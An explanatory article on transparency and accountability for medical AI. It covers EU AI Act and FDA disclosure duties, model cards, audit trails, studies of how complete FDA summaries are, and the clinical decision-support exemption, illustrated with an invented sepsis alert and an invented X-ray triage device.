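# Transparency and accountability in medical AI: developer disclosure, audit trails and professional oversight

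## What transparency and accountability mean for a clinical AI tool

Clinical AI tools are programs that help health workers detect disease, predict which patients will get worse or choose a treatment. Developers train them on past patient data, so their outputs are statistical judgements, and some are wrong even when the software is working properly. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written transparency and accountability rules on what developers must disclose, what the software must record and who must review its output. People use "transparency" for at least four different things, and they often call someone "accountable" without saying to whom or for what.

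A tool's developer is the company or institution that builds it and puts it on the market. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", a word that in American health care means a clinician or a hospital. The deployer is the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses the tool. Much also depends on whether the tool is legally a medical device. An AI-enabled medical device is software whose intended purpose brings it under a device regulator's rules. Decision-support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, may or may not be a device.

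### Two invented tools

Two imaginary products make the differences easier to see.

The sepsis alert runs inside a hospital's record software. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and treatment works best when it starts early. Every fifteen minutes the alert reads each inpatient's vital signs and laboratory results, calculates a risk score from 0 to 100, and messages a nurse if the score passes 60. The record-software company built the model, and the hospital chose the threshold. The company sells the alert in the United States without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It relies on a legal exemption for some decision-support software, though the FDA could dispute that the exemption applies.

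The X-ray triage device checks chest X-rays for signs of a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. If it finds any, it moves the image to the top of the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist still reads every image, so if the software misses a pneumothorax, the patient stays in the ordinary queue, which may be hours long at night. A specialist imaging company built the tool, which is classed as a medical device in both the United States and Europe.

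### Four things called transparency

Disclosure is general information about the tool, such as its purpose, the data behind it, its measured accuracy and its known limits, and it is the same for every patient. Suppose the developer of the sepsis alert discloses that in testing the alert caught 80 of every 100 patients who went on to develop sepsis. A hospital can plan for the missed cases, for instance by keeping its ordinary nursing checks in place, but staff can't tell from the figure whether the alert will miss sepsis in a particular patient.

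An explanation accounts for a single output, such as one patient's score of 71. The software might list the inputs that raised the score most, such as a fast heart rate and a high lactate level, and the X-ray device might colour the part of the image that most influenced its result. These displays are usually approximations, calculated afterwards, of what a complicated model did. A coloured patch over the right lung shows where the model was sensitive, but not what the model detected there. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the law of that name, lists the difficulty of finding out why an AI system reached a decision among the reasons for regulation.

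Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a past event. It depends on an audit trail, a time-stamped record of what the software received, what it produced and what people did next. An audit trail does not have to explain the software's output. A log entry showing that version 3.2 of the model produced a score of 58 at 02:15 is useful to an investigator even if nobody can explain the score.

Notice to patients means telling them that an AI tool is used in their care. It can be a single nontechnical sentence on a form. Without it, a patient who is harmed may never learn that there is a log to ask for.

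A hospital can have developer disclosure, an audit trail or professional oversight without having the other two. If a patient dies of sepsis and no nurse responded to an alert, the developer's disclosure shows that the tool can be expected to miss some cases, but only the audit trail can show what happened this time. The score may have stayed at 58, just under the hospital's alert threshold. The laboratory feed may have failed, so that the model was using the previous day's results. Or the alert may have fired and gone unread on a phone for two hours. Who should answer the family's questions depends on which of these happened.

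### Accountability as a relation

Accountability means answering to someone for something, on the basis of evidence. Scholars of public administration usually add that whoever hears the answer must be able to act on it, such as by refusing a licence, awarding damages or cancelling a contract. By this definition, "the hospital is accountable for its AI" is incomplete until we specify whom the hospital answers to and for what. It might answer to a court for setting the AI's threshold too high, or to an inspector for having too few nurses on the night shift, and these cases need different evidence.

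| Who answers | To whom | For what, with the sepsis alert | For what, with the X-ray triage device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Buyers, courts, certification bodies and, for a device, the device regulator or assessor | The model's design, and the accuracy figures in the sales material | The evidence behind its market authorisation, and faults that come to light after sale |
| Hospital | Patients, inspectors, courts | Buying the alert, setting the threshold at 60, having staff free to respond | Checking that the device works with its own scanners, and limiting the wait for unflagged images |
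| Clinician | Employer, licensing board, patients, courts | The response to an alert, and to a visibly sick patient without one | The reading of the image, flagged or not |
| Regulator | Legislature, courts, the public | Deciding whether to treat the alert as a device | Authorising the device, and acting on incident reports |

The kinds of transparency are relevant to different cells of this table. Disclosure is evidence about decisions made in advance, namely what the developer claimed and whether the hospital had reason to believe it. Traceability is evidence about a specific event, and a dispute over one patient's care will mostly depend on it. Explanation is most useful at the bedside, where it may help a clinician decide whether to override the tool. It is weaker as evidence months later because it may not reflect what the model actually computed. Notice proves very little about anyone's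 conduct, but it puts the patient in a position to ask questions.

It also matters who holds the evidence. A technical file in a regulator's archive lets the regulator question the developer, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't read it. The FDA never reviewed the American sepsis alert, so no such file exists, and the hospital depends on whatever the record company chooses or is required to show its customers.

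### How a tool reaches the market

The FDA sorts medical devices by risk and has three main routes to market. Most AI devices use the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called its predicate. For imaging software, the evidence is often a test on stored images, without a trial on patients. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate and carry low or moderate risk. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new device category, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. Radiology triage software began this way in 2018 with ContaCT, a stroke-detection program from Viz.ai, so the invented X-ray device can go through 510(k). Premarket approval, which few AI tools go through, is for the highest-risk devices and requires the most evidence, usually clinical trials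 that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Certification by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) applies to the record software around the sepsis alert and doesn't establish that the sepsis score is accurate. Private bodies authorised by ONC test whether the software can perform a list of functions, such as exchanging records in standard formats. Developers seek certification voluntarily, but hospitals that don't use certified health IT lose Medicare money, so the large vendors all have it. ONC has used certification to make vendors supply information about predictive tools.

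The EU has no central agency that authorises devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the developer assembles the technical documentation and, for most devices above the lowest risk class, hires a notified body, which is an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. The notified body examines the documentation and the developer's quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing and complaints) and issues a certificate. The developer can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it across the EU. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls above the lowest class, so the sepsis alert would probably need a certificate in the EU, even though the American version has no FDA review. Great Britain has its own device regulations and regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, and the AI Act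 is not part of its law.

### The EU AI Act on top of device law

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to AI in every sector and covers medical devices through its category of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which include the EU Medical Device Regulation. Second, the product must need assessment by a third party, which for devices means a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concluded that the vast majority of AI-enabled devices meet both conditions, except a narrow group that developers may certify themselves. The X-ray device is therefore high-risk, and so is the sepsis alert if it needs a certificate.

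High-risk status brings duties in areas such as data, logging, instructions for the hospital and human oversight. These duties do not yet apply to devices. They were due to begin on 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had proposed a looser deadline in November 2025. The duties for devices would have begun twelve months after it confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the condition and fixed the date. In the final vote in June, Parliament voted 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The adopted text, published in the Official Journal of the European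 Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

Missing standards were a main reason for the delay. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, but without one it has to argue from the Act's wording that it complies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others were still in development, with 22 months to go.

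Tools can also be high-risk because of how they are used. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include sorting patients for emergency care. Duties for the listed uses begin earlier, on 2 December 2027. If a medical device also falls under Annex III, its developer follows the assessment procedure in device law.

Products already on sale get a grace period. Under the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If the imaging company sells its first X-ray device to a hospital in Lyon in early 2028, it can keep selling the same model elsewhere after August without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline. Two hospitals could therefore buy very similar devices in 2029 with quite different documentation,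 and a developer has some reason to delay a redesign.

Developers will need only one assessment. According to Sidley, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements within the ordinary device assessment, and developers can use one quality management system for both laws. The amendment lets existing device notified bodies assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties start, so bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act.

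### Whether devices will stay under the direct regime

Device makers wanted their products moved to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly and AI requirements come through the product's own legislation. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. Parliament had proposed the same for medical devices, but the final deal left them in Section A. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade body, credited the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany and regretted that there was no such pressure for medical technology.

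To remove duplication for devices, the Commission must adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The new Article 2(13) confines this power to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which are mostly about developers. It does not cover Article 26, which sets out the duties of hospitals and other deployers. The Commission could therefore substantially reduce the duties of the X-ray device's developer, but this provision gives it no power to change the hospital's.

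In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. For devices, that is fair so far, since the duties are the same and start a year later. Her assessment could look wrong by the end of 2027 if the Commission uses its new power broadly.

A separate Commission proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would go much further. It would revise the EU Medical Device Regulation and its sister law on laboratory tests. According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework, and the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. Parliament's public health committee has since approved its own version, which largely keeps the Commission's text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS,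 a professional society for regulatory specialists. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December 2026.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection companies, warned after the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. In its statement on the Council's position, *Medizinprodukte*, the association welcomed some progress but objected to fewer independent checks and weaker AI safety requirements. Some of its members earn fees from device assessments, and MedTech Europe's members pay those fees, so both groups have a financial interest in how much checking is required.

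None of this is law yet. Parliament is expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU (2026), and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text. If the new rules take effect before 2 August 2028, most of the AI Act's high-risk duties may never apply directly to medical devices. Otherwise both regimes will apply side by side from that date.

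## What device developers must disclose to regulators, buyers and the public

The company that makes the invented X-ray triage device knows which hospitals supplied its training images, who labelled them, how the finished model scored in testing and how many earlier versions did worse. The regulator sees much of this information, and a hospital that buys the device gets a manual containing a fraction of it. The public gets a short summary in the United States and usually no official summary in the EU.

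### The file that goes to the FDA

To obtain 510(k) clearance, a company sends the FDA a marketing submission that describes the device and its screens, the risks, the source of the training data, how the model works, and the test results. Most of the submission stays confidential. After clearance, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing it.

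The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dated 7 January 2025, describes in detail what a submission to the agency should contain when the device uses AI. FDA guidance does not generally bind developers, "should" in it means only a recommendation, and the pages of this draft are marked "Not for Implementation". Companies still have reason to follow it, because reviewers can ask for more information during a review and the draft is a good indication of what they will ask for.

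Progress towards a final version has been slow. The comment period closed in April 2025 with 48 submissions, according to the Medmarc company blog post *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only advanced kinds. The National Health Council, a US umbrella group for patient organisations, welcomed the draft. The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list of planned guidance for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the agency had made it a top priority for the next twelve months. No final version seems to have appeared since.

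The 2025 draft builds on principles that the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published jointly in June 2024. According to MedDeviceGuide, a regulatory guide site, the principles cover labelling, interface design and public disclosure. They are framed as questions about who needs information on a device, why they need it, what it should include, and where, when and how to provide it. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, by FDA scientists (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), laid the groundwork a few months earlier. It called for product information designed around its readers and noted that few AI products gave consumers an understandable explanation of how the algorithms work, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA defines 'transparency' for AI medical devices*. The principles are not binding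 in any of the three countries. They mainly influenced the draft's definition of transparency, which covers only information that people "can understand and act on".

Part of the file describes how the company ran its tests, which nobody can judge from the results alone. The FDA recommends that developers finalize the test plan before testing begins, keep the people who build the model away from the test data, and justify any test they ran more than once. Suppose the X-ray device failed its first test, then passed on the same images after the company adjusted the model. An FDA reviewer who knew this could discount the result. A hospital would probably never learn of it, because the FDA's recommended contents for the manual and the public summary do not include failed or repeated tests.

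### What the hospital receives

Hospitals get the labelling, a legal term for the manual and other written material that comes with a device. By law, the labelling of a prescription device must let a licensed practitioner use it safely and for its intended purpose. The general labelling rule was not written for AI, but the FDA suggests that one way to comply is to give clear information about the model, its performance and its place in the device.

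If the imaging company followed the draft, it would name the compatible X-ray machines in its manual and explain what a flag means. It would describe the training and test images, including their sources and number, the patients' demographics, and who decided which images truly showed a pneumothorax. It would report accuracy with confidence intervals, break the results down by patient group, and list every known limitation. If hospital staff can change the threshold for a flag, the company would also give the accuracy at different settings and explain how to tell which setting is active. The FDA also wants developers to define terms that look obvious. For example, a hospital and a developer may both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other records what the patient reported.

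US law does not generally require the developer of a 510(k) device to post its labelling, including the manual, so a hospital comparing three triage products may have to request it from each sales department. The hospital will probably see the marketing first, which is not always reliable. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023) compared marketing material with 119 510(k) summaries, which they could do only because the summaries are public. The two did not match in 12.6% of cases, and the match was debatable in another 6.7%. Some companies were advertising AI capabilities that the FDA had not cleared.

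### What the public can read

The FDA posts a summary for most of the devices it authorises. For a 510(k) device, the regulation requires the summary to include enough detail to show why the FDA found the product substantially equivalent to its predicate. A summary that meets this requirement can still be of little use to a hospital deciding what to buy.

The FDA's draft would bring the two purposes closer together. It recommends that the summary state that the device uses AI and how, name the class of model and its limitations, and describe the development and test data, including demographics and how the developer kept the two sets separate. The summary should also include a measure of statistical uncertainty and, where relevant, explain how the developer will update the model. Developers may leave out patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and they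 initially decide what falls into those categories.

A 510(k) applicant can also file a "510(k) statement" instead of a summary, promising to send anyone who asks the safety and effectiveness information in its submission, excluding trade secrets, within 30 days. Someone who requests this information might learn more than they would from a summary, but someone who only browses the FDA's database learns almost nothing.

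### The FDA's example model card

A model card is a short standard document stating a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. The FDA suggests one, without requiring it, for both the manual and the public summary. Its example has these fields:

- device information: name, version, date and model architecture
- regulatory status, if the card appears outside the public summary
- description: intended users and use, instructions, benefits, inputs and outputs, place in the clinical workflow, and how much the device automates
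- performance and limitations: accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases and failure modes, gaps in the data, and the evidence behind the figures
- risk management: possible harms, how a hospital can test the device locally, and arrangements for monitoring and updates
- development: the source, type, size and quality of the data used to build the model

The draft also includes a completed card and summary for a fictional program that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". Its developer trained the program on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks and tested it on data from 25,000 patients in five health systems. In that test, sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the program flags) was 84%. But the table comparing the program with its predicate lists a sensitivity of 87% for the program and 82% for the predicate, with the conclusion that the new program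 performs better.

The 87% comes from development data that the developer set aside to check the model while building it. Such a figure tends to overstate a model's performance, because the data come from the same hospitals as the training data. The separate test gave 84%, which reduces the lead over the predicate from five percentage points to two and falls inside the predicate's confidence interval of 78% to 85%. The completed card lists both figures, in different places, so an attentive reader could catch the problem. The example also uses the letters A and B for both the two training hospitals and two of the five test sites, without making clear whether they are the same places.

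The mix-up is easy to make because AI developers often use "validation" to mean checks during model tuning, whereas device law uses it to mean proof that the finished product meets its intended use. The FDA warns about this confusion earlier in the same draft. If the agency's own staff can still put a development figure in a comparison table, a buyer should ask which data any accuracy figure comes from.

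### A card for the X-ray device

Here is a short card for the invented X-ray triage device, with invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Device | Version 2.1, March 2026; convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Moves adult chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax up the worklist; a radiologist still reads every image |
| Input | Frontal X-rays from fixed machines by three named manufacturers |
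| Development data | 60,000 images from two hospital networks |
| Test data | 2,000 stored images from three other hospitals; 400 show a pneumothorax, 60 of them small |
| Reference standard | Majority verdict of three radiologists |
| Sensitivity | 90% (95% confidence interval 87% to 93%) |
| Specificity | 95% (94% to 96%) |
| Positive predictive value | 82% in the test images |
| Speed | A flag appears 40 seconds after the image arrives, on average |
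| Known limits | No tests on children or on portable bedside machines |

Specificity is the share of images without a pneumothorax that the device does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. The positive predictive value of 82% applies to the test images, of which one in five showed a pneumothorax. It will be lower at a hospital where the condition is rarer. Suppose that only one in fifty X-rays at the buyer's hospital shows a pneumothorax. Out of 1,000 images, 20 will show one, and the device will flag 18 of them. It will also flag 49 of the other 980 images, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, will be correct.

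This calculation is probably the most useful thing a buyer can get from the card, and it takes five minutes. The hospital can plan for about 67 flags per 1,000 images, warn its radiologists that most will be false alarms, and make sure that the two missed patients don't wait all night. The FDA's Disease X example gives a similar calculation in plain language, with 168 correct positives and 136 false positives among 1,000 patients, but for a population where the disease is as common as in the study.

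The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same at the new hospital, but the buyer can't confirm this from the card. The device could have caught only 36 of the 60 small pneumothoraces (60%) and 324 of the other 340 (95%), and its overall sensitivity would still be exactly 90%. At a hospital where half of the pneumothoraces are small, it would then catch about 78% of all pneumothoraces, even though every figure on the card is accurate. To rule this out, the buyer needs the results by size, which the company has but left off the card.

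The buyer also can't tell how the company chose its 2,000 images. If staff dropped blurred images, or those on which the three radiologists disagreed, the test was easier than ordinary work. The buyer can't tell from the speed figure how much sooner anyone will look at a flagged X-ray. If the only radiologist on duty at night is busy with a trauma case, an instant flag may change nothing. The card has no data on whether patients do better, and the test on stored images could not have produced any.

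The decision is easier for an intensive care unit, because its patients mostly have X-rays on portable machines and the card shows that the company never tested the device on those. Listed limitations are often more useful to a buyer than the accuracy figures. Listing a limitation may not satisfy the regulator, though, since the FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

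### The same device in the EU

In the EU, the notified body examines the company's technical documentation, and national authorities can demand it. Both have duties of confidentiality, and hospitals have no general right to see the documentation. Hospitals do receive the instructions for use, which must cover the device's purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance, its remaining risks and, for software, the hardware and network it needs.

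The EU also requires a public summary of a device's main safety and performance aspects and the outcome of its clinical evaluation, but only for implantable devices and those in Class III, the highest risk class. The X-ray device would most likely fall into Class IIa or IIb. Most AI devices therefore have no public summary, according to *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, an analysis from December 2023. At that time the EU's device database, EUDAMED, identified software but did not show whether it used AI. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, so researchers can count them and score their summaries, but they would have trouble compiling such a list for Europe.

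Developers thus largely decide what Europeans can read about their devices. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 study, scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products against a transparency questionnaire. The best product earned 60.9% of the available points and the worst 6.4%. All 14 had public descriptions of their inputs and outputs, but only five disclosed where their training data came from and only three disclosed when it was collected. The four products without scientific publications scored lowest. In an earlier survey by van Leeuwen and colleagues, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, only 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products had peer-reviewed performance data.

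From August 2028, Articles 11 and 13 of the AI Act will add to the documentation required for devices. Under Article 11, before selling a high-risk system, the developer must write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the design choices, the origin and labelling of the training data, the test methods, signed and dated test reports, and the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for the groups of people it is meant for. A device developer can combine this with its device-law documentation in a single file. The notified body and the authorities will read it, as they do the existing documentation.

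Under Article 13, the developer must design the system so that deployers such as the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the accuracy that the hospital can expect and the circumstances that could reduce it, foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect the system's logs. For the X-ray device, these requirements go well beyond the general wording of current device law. However, some of the items that a buyer would most want are qualified. For instance, the developer must provide information about the training and test data only "when appropriate", and makes the first judgement about when that is.

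Neither article requires developers to disclose anything to the public. The Act creates a public database of high-risk systems, but registration covers the uses listed in Annex III, so the X-ray device, which is high-risk because of device law, does not have to be registered. The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission limit how both articles apply to devices, so the final duties may be lighter than those in the present text.

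### How complete the American summaries are

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked the FDA summaries of 691 devices for a list of basic items. The summaries gave no study design for 323 devices (46.7%) and no patient demographics for 660 (95.5%), and more than half gave no training sample size. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patient outcomes. Without the study design, a reader can't tell whether an accuracy figure comes from stored images or from patients followed over time.

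Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, applied a more demanding test. They searched 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords such as "bias", "robustness" and "traceability". Seven researchers then read the matching passages and judged whether each contained real evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in health care. Passing mentions did not count; to score on fairness, for example, a summary had to report something like results for separate patient groups or a strategy for reducing bias.

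The researchers excluded 586 summaries because they found no relevant evidence in them, and scored the other 519. Of these, 128 had evidence on none of the six principles, 151 on one and 112 on two. Only three had evidence on five principles, and none had evidence on all six. Evidence of robustness, which includes stress tests and performance on images from different scanners, appeared in 57.6%. Evidence of traceability appeared in 8.3% and of explainability in 3.5%.

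The abstract reports that nearly a quarter of summaries had no evidence on any principle, but this counts only the 519 that remained after the researchers excluded 586 for lack of evidence. Of all 1,105 summaries collected, 714 (65%) had none, and about 27% had evidence on robustness. FUTURE-AI is not law, and developers had no duty to cover its six principles. A summary with a low score is of limited use for judging trustworthiness, but the company may have followed every rule.

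Reporting also did not clearly improve over the five years. The odds of covering at least three principles rose by 2% with each later year of clearance (odds ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19), which is indistinguishable from no change. The FDA's draft appeared in 2025, the last year of the period, so it is too early to tell whether it has made a difference.

A third group, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, they linked 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial and found three studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, as HealthDay reported. They traced trial registrations through links in the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so they would have missed any trial whose developer left the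 link out. The 2.5% therefore partly reflects poor disclosure.

The same problem affects this whole literature, because public documents may not show all the evidence the FDA received. *The illusion of safety*, a 2025 review of public FDA documents, often found no account of testing procedures or validation cohorts, and questioned whether the FDA's oversight was adequate. But *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, a preprint, argues that a developer may have tested a device thoroughly even if outsiders can see little of the testing. According to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*, the researchers Diab and Lotter found it surprisingly hard to establish what evidence the FDA had received for a device, partly because the agency's framework is deliberately flexible.

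The distinction is correct, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept much of it. In remarks reported by AuntMinnie, they said that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency has information that clinicians can't read. But a hospital without that information can't distinguish a well-tested device with a poor summary from a badly tested one, so it has to treat them alike or trust that the FDA has told them apart.

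### The developers' case for secrecy

Companies have a reasonable argument that disclosure would expose trade secrets. A good set of labelled X-rays can take years and a lot of money to assemble, and rivals would like to copy the methods used to clean and label it. The 510(k) route makes this worse, because a competitor may use the device as the predicate for its own and could learn from detailed public results what it has to match.

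That is a good reason to withhold the model, the images and the labelling methods, but a much weaker one to withhold the study design, the number of patients and their demographics, the items Lin and colleagues found missing. Nobody can rebuild an X-ray model from knowing that its test included 400 cases of pneumothorax. Scores in the European study ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, which suggests that companies have a choice, since some sell their products while disclosing far more than others.

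Developers sometimes lack the information they are asked to disclose. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (2022) used detailed questions to assess three medical AI tools, which scored 67%, 67% and 59% for transparency. The two major obstacles were business constraints and the limited information that came with datasets from outside sources. This evidence is anecdotal, but if it holds more widely, a stricter disclosure rule would work partly by making developers demand better records from the hospitals and companies that supply their data.

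Developers can also game a test if they know exactly which images it will use. They can tune their models to those images, which makes the score much less meaningful. The usual solution is to keep the test images secret and publish a description of them with the results. But secrecy about results also allows gaming, because a company that discloses only one accuracy figure can choose the most flattering. An outsider who sees only that figure cannot catch the kind of switch in the FDA's Disease X table.

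Business groups also object to the cost. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber was discussing rules for generative AI devices in general, and said they could err in either direction. The extra cost of a first disclosure summary should be modest, because the company has already written most of the material for the FDA. Keeping cards and manuals accurate through every software update costs more, and that cost will burden small companies most. Disclosure may also bring in revenue, since the FDA states that appropriate information more than doubles people's willingness to use a device, though it gives no reference for the figure.

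Much of the conflict disappears when developers disclose to buyers rather than to the public. A hospital can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the full test report, including the results for small pneumothoraces, without any competitor seeing it. Large hospital groups can insist on this before they buy. Small rural hospitals usually can't, and they are less likely to have staff who can interpret the report, so they depend most on what developers must disclose to everyone.

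## Disclosure for decision-support software in health records

Device law requires a manual for the X-ray triage device, but not for the sepsis alert if its developer is right that the alert is exempt. Hospitals have had two other ways to learn about tools like the alert. First, the exemption covers software only if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations, which gives developers a reason to explain that basis. Second, since January 2025, ONC has required certified record software to provide 31 facts about each predictive tool that comes with it. This requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

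### The exemption from device law

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software qualifies only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as heart-monitor leads.
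2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend anyone to rely primarily on them in deciding about a patient.

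The X-ray triage device does not qualify because it analyses images. Apps that advise patients or their families do not qualify either, because recommendations must go to a professional.

Developers decide whether their software qualifies without asking the FDA first. The agency explains how it interprets the criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance includes 32 examples of software that the FDA considers a device, and many developers will find one close to their own product.

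### What independent review requires

The FDA recommends that, to pass the independent-review test, a developer state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. The developer should also list the inputs, explain their relevance and specify the data quality they need. It should describe in plain language how it built and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can judge whether the data resemble their own patients and for which patients the tool might perform poorly. The software should present each recommendation with relevant facts about the patient, including a warning if an input was missing or corrupted. The FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

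A well-documented device's manual would also contain much of this information, but the FDA doesn't check an exempt developer's documentation before the software goes on sale.

The FDA also considers how much the software automates and how quickly the clinician has to decide. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A doctor might start unnecessary antibiotics because the sepsis alert fired, or, if it didn't fire, a nurse might overlook a patient who is visibly getting worse. The FDA argues that the bias grows when people have to act fast, because they have no time to weigh other information. It therefore does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can pass the test, however much the developer discloses.

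### The sepsis alert under the FDA's guidance

One of the 32 examples is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a professional. The FDA calls it a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions. On that reading, the fictional record-software company is selling a device that the FDA has never authorised.

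The company would have a weak argument under the guidance if it replied that a score from 0 to 100 estimates risk and is not a diagnosis. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from a few well-established inputs, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The sepsis alert is much closer to the 24-hour tool.

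A better argument is that the statute doesn't mention urgency. Congress required that a professional be able to review the basis of a recommendation, and a nurse who spends two minutes on the vital signs and laboratory results behind a score of 71 has arguably done so. The FDA interprets the statute to mean that urgency rules out such a review, but a court might disagree.

The company could also change the product, for example by replacing the alarm with a list of high-risk patients for the morning round. Whether that would help depends on what counts as time-critical. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left this question open. In one example, software uses measurements such as daily heart rate to predict which heart-failure patients will need a hospital stay, and the FDA considers even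 that decision time-critical. This suggests that the agency takes a broad view and would probably consider a daily sepsis list time-critical too.

According to Covington, the FDA's January revision kept the agency's overall approach but moved urgency to the independent-review test. The 2022 version had dealt with urgency under the criterion about recommendations. At least one passage in the revised guidance still tied urgency to the old criterion, perhaps by oversight, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decisions.

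The alert's inputs may also take it outside the exemption. The FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but repeated measurements can form a "pattern", which software must not analyze if it is to stay exempt. Routine vital signs from separate bedside visits generally don't count as a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do in an example about software that warns when patients are getting worse. The alert recalculates its score every fifteen minutes, but how often new measurements reach the record matters more. The alert may avoid this problem on a ward where nurses take vital signs every four hours, but probably not in an intensive care unit where monitors feed the record continuously.

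### Whether disclosure can make a complex model reviewable

For decisions that aren't urgent, full disclosure might be enough to keep software from being classed as a device. The FDA describes software that suggests follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram, using a model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The decision isn't urgent, and the labelling states the purpose, users, patients and outputs. The FDA still considers the software a device, but only because information is missing. The doctor can't tell which items from the record the software used or which variables most influenced its recommendation. The developer also gives no details showing that the development and validation data were independent, such as how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.

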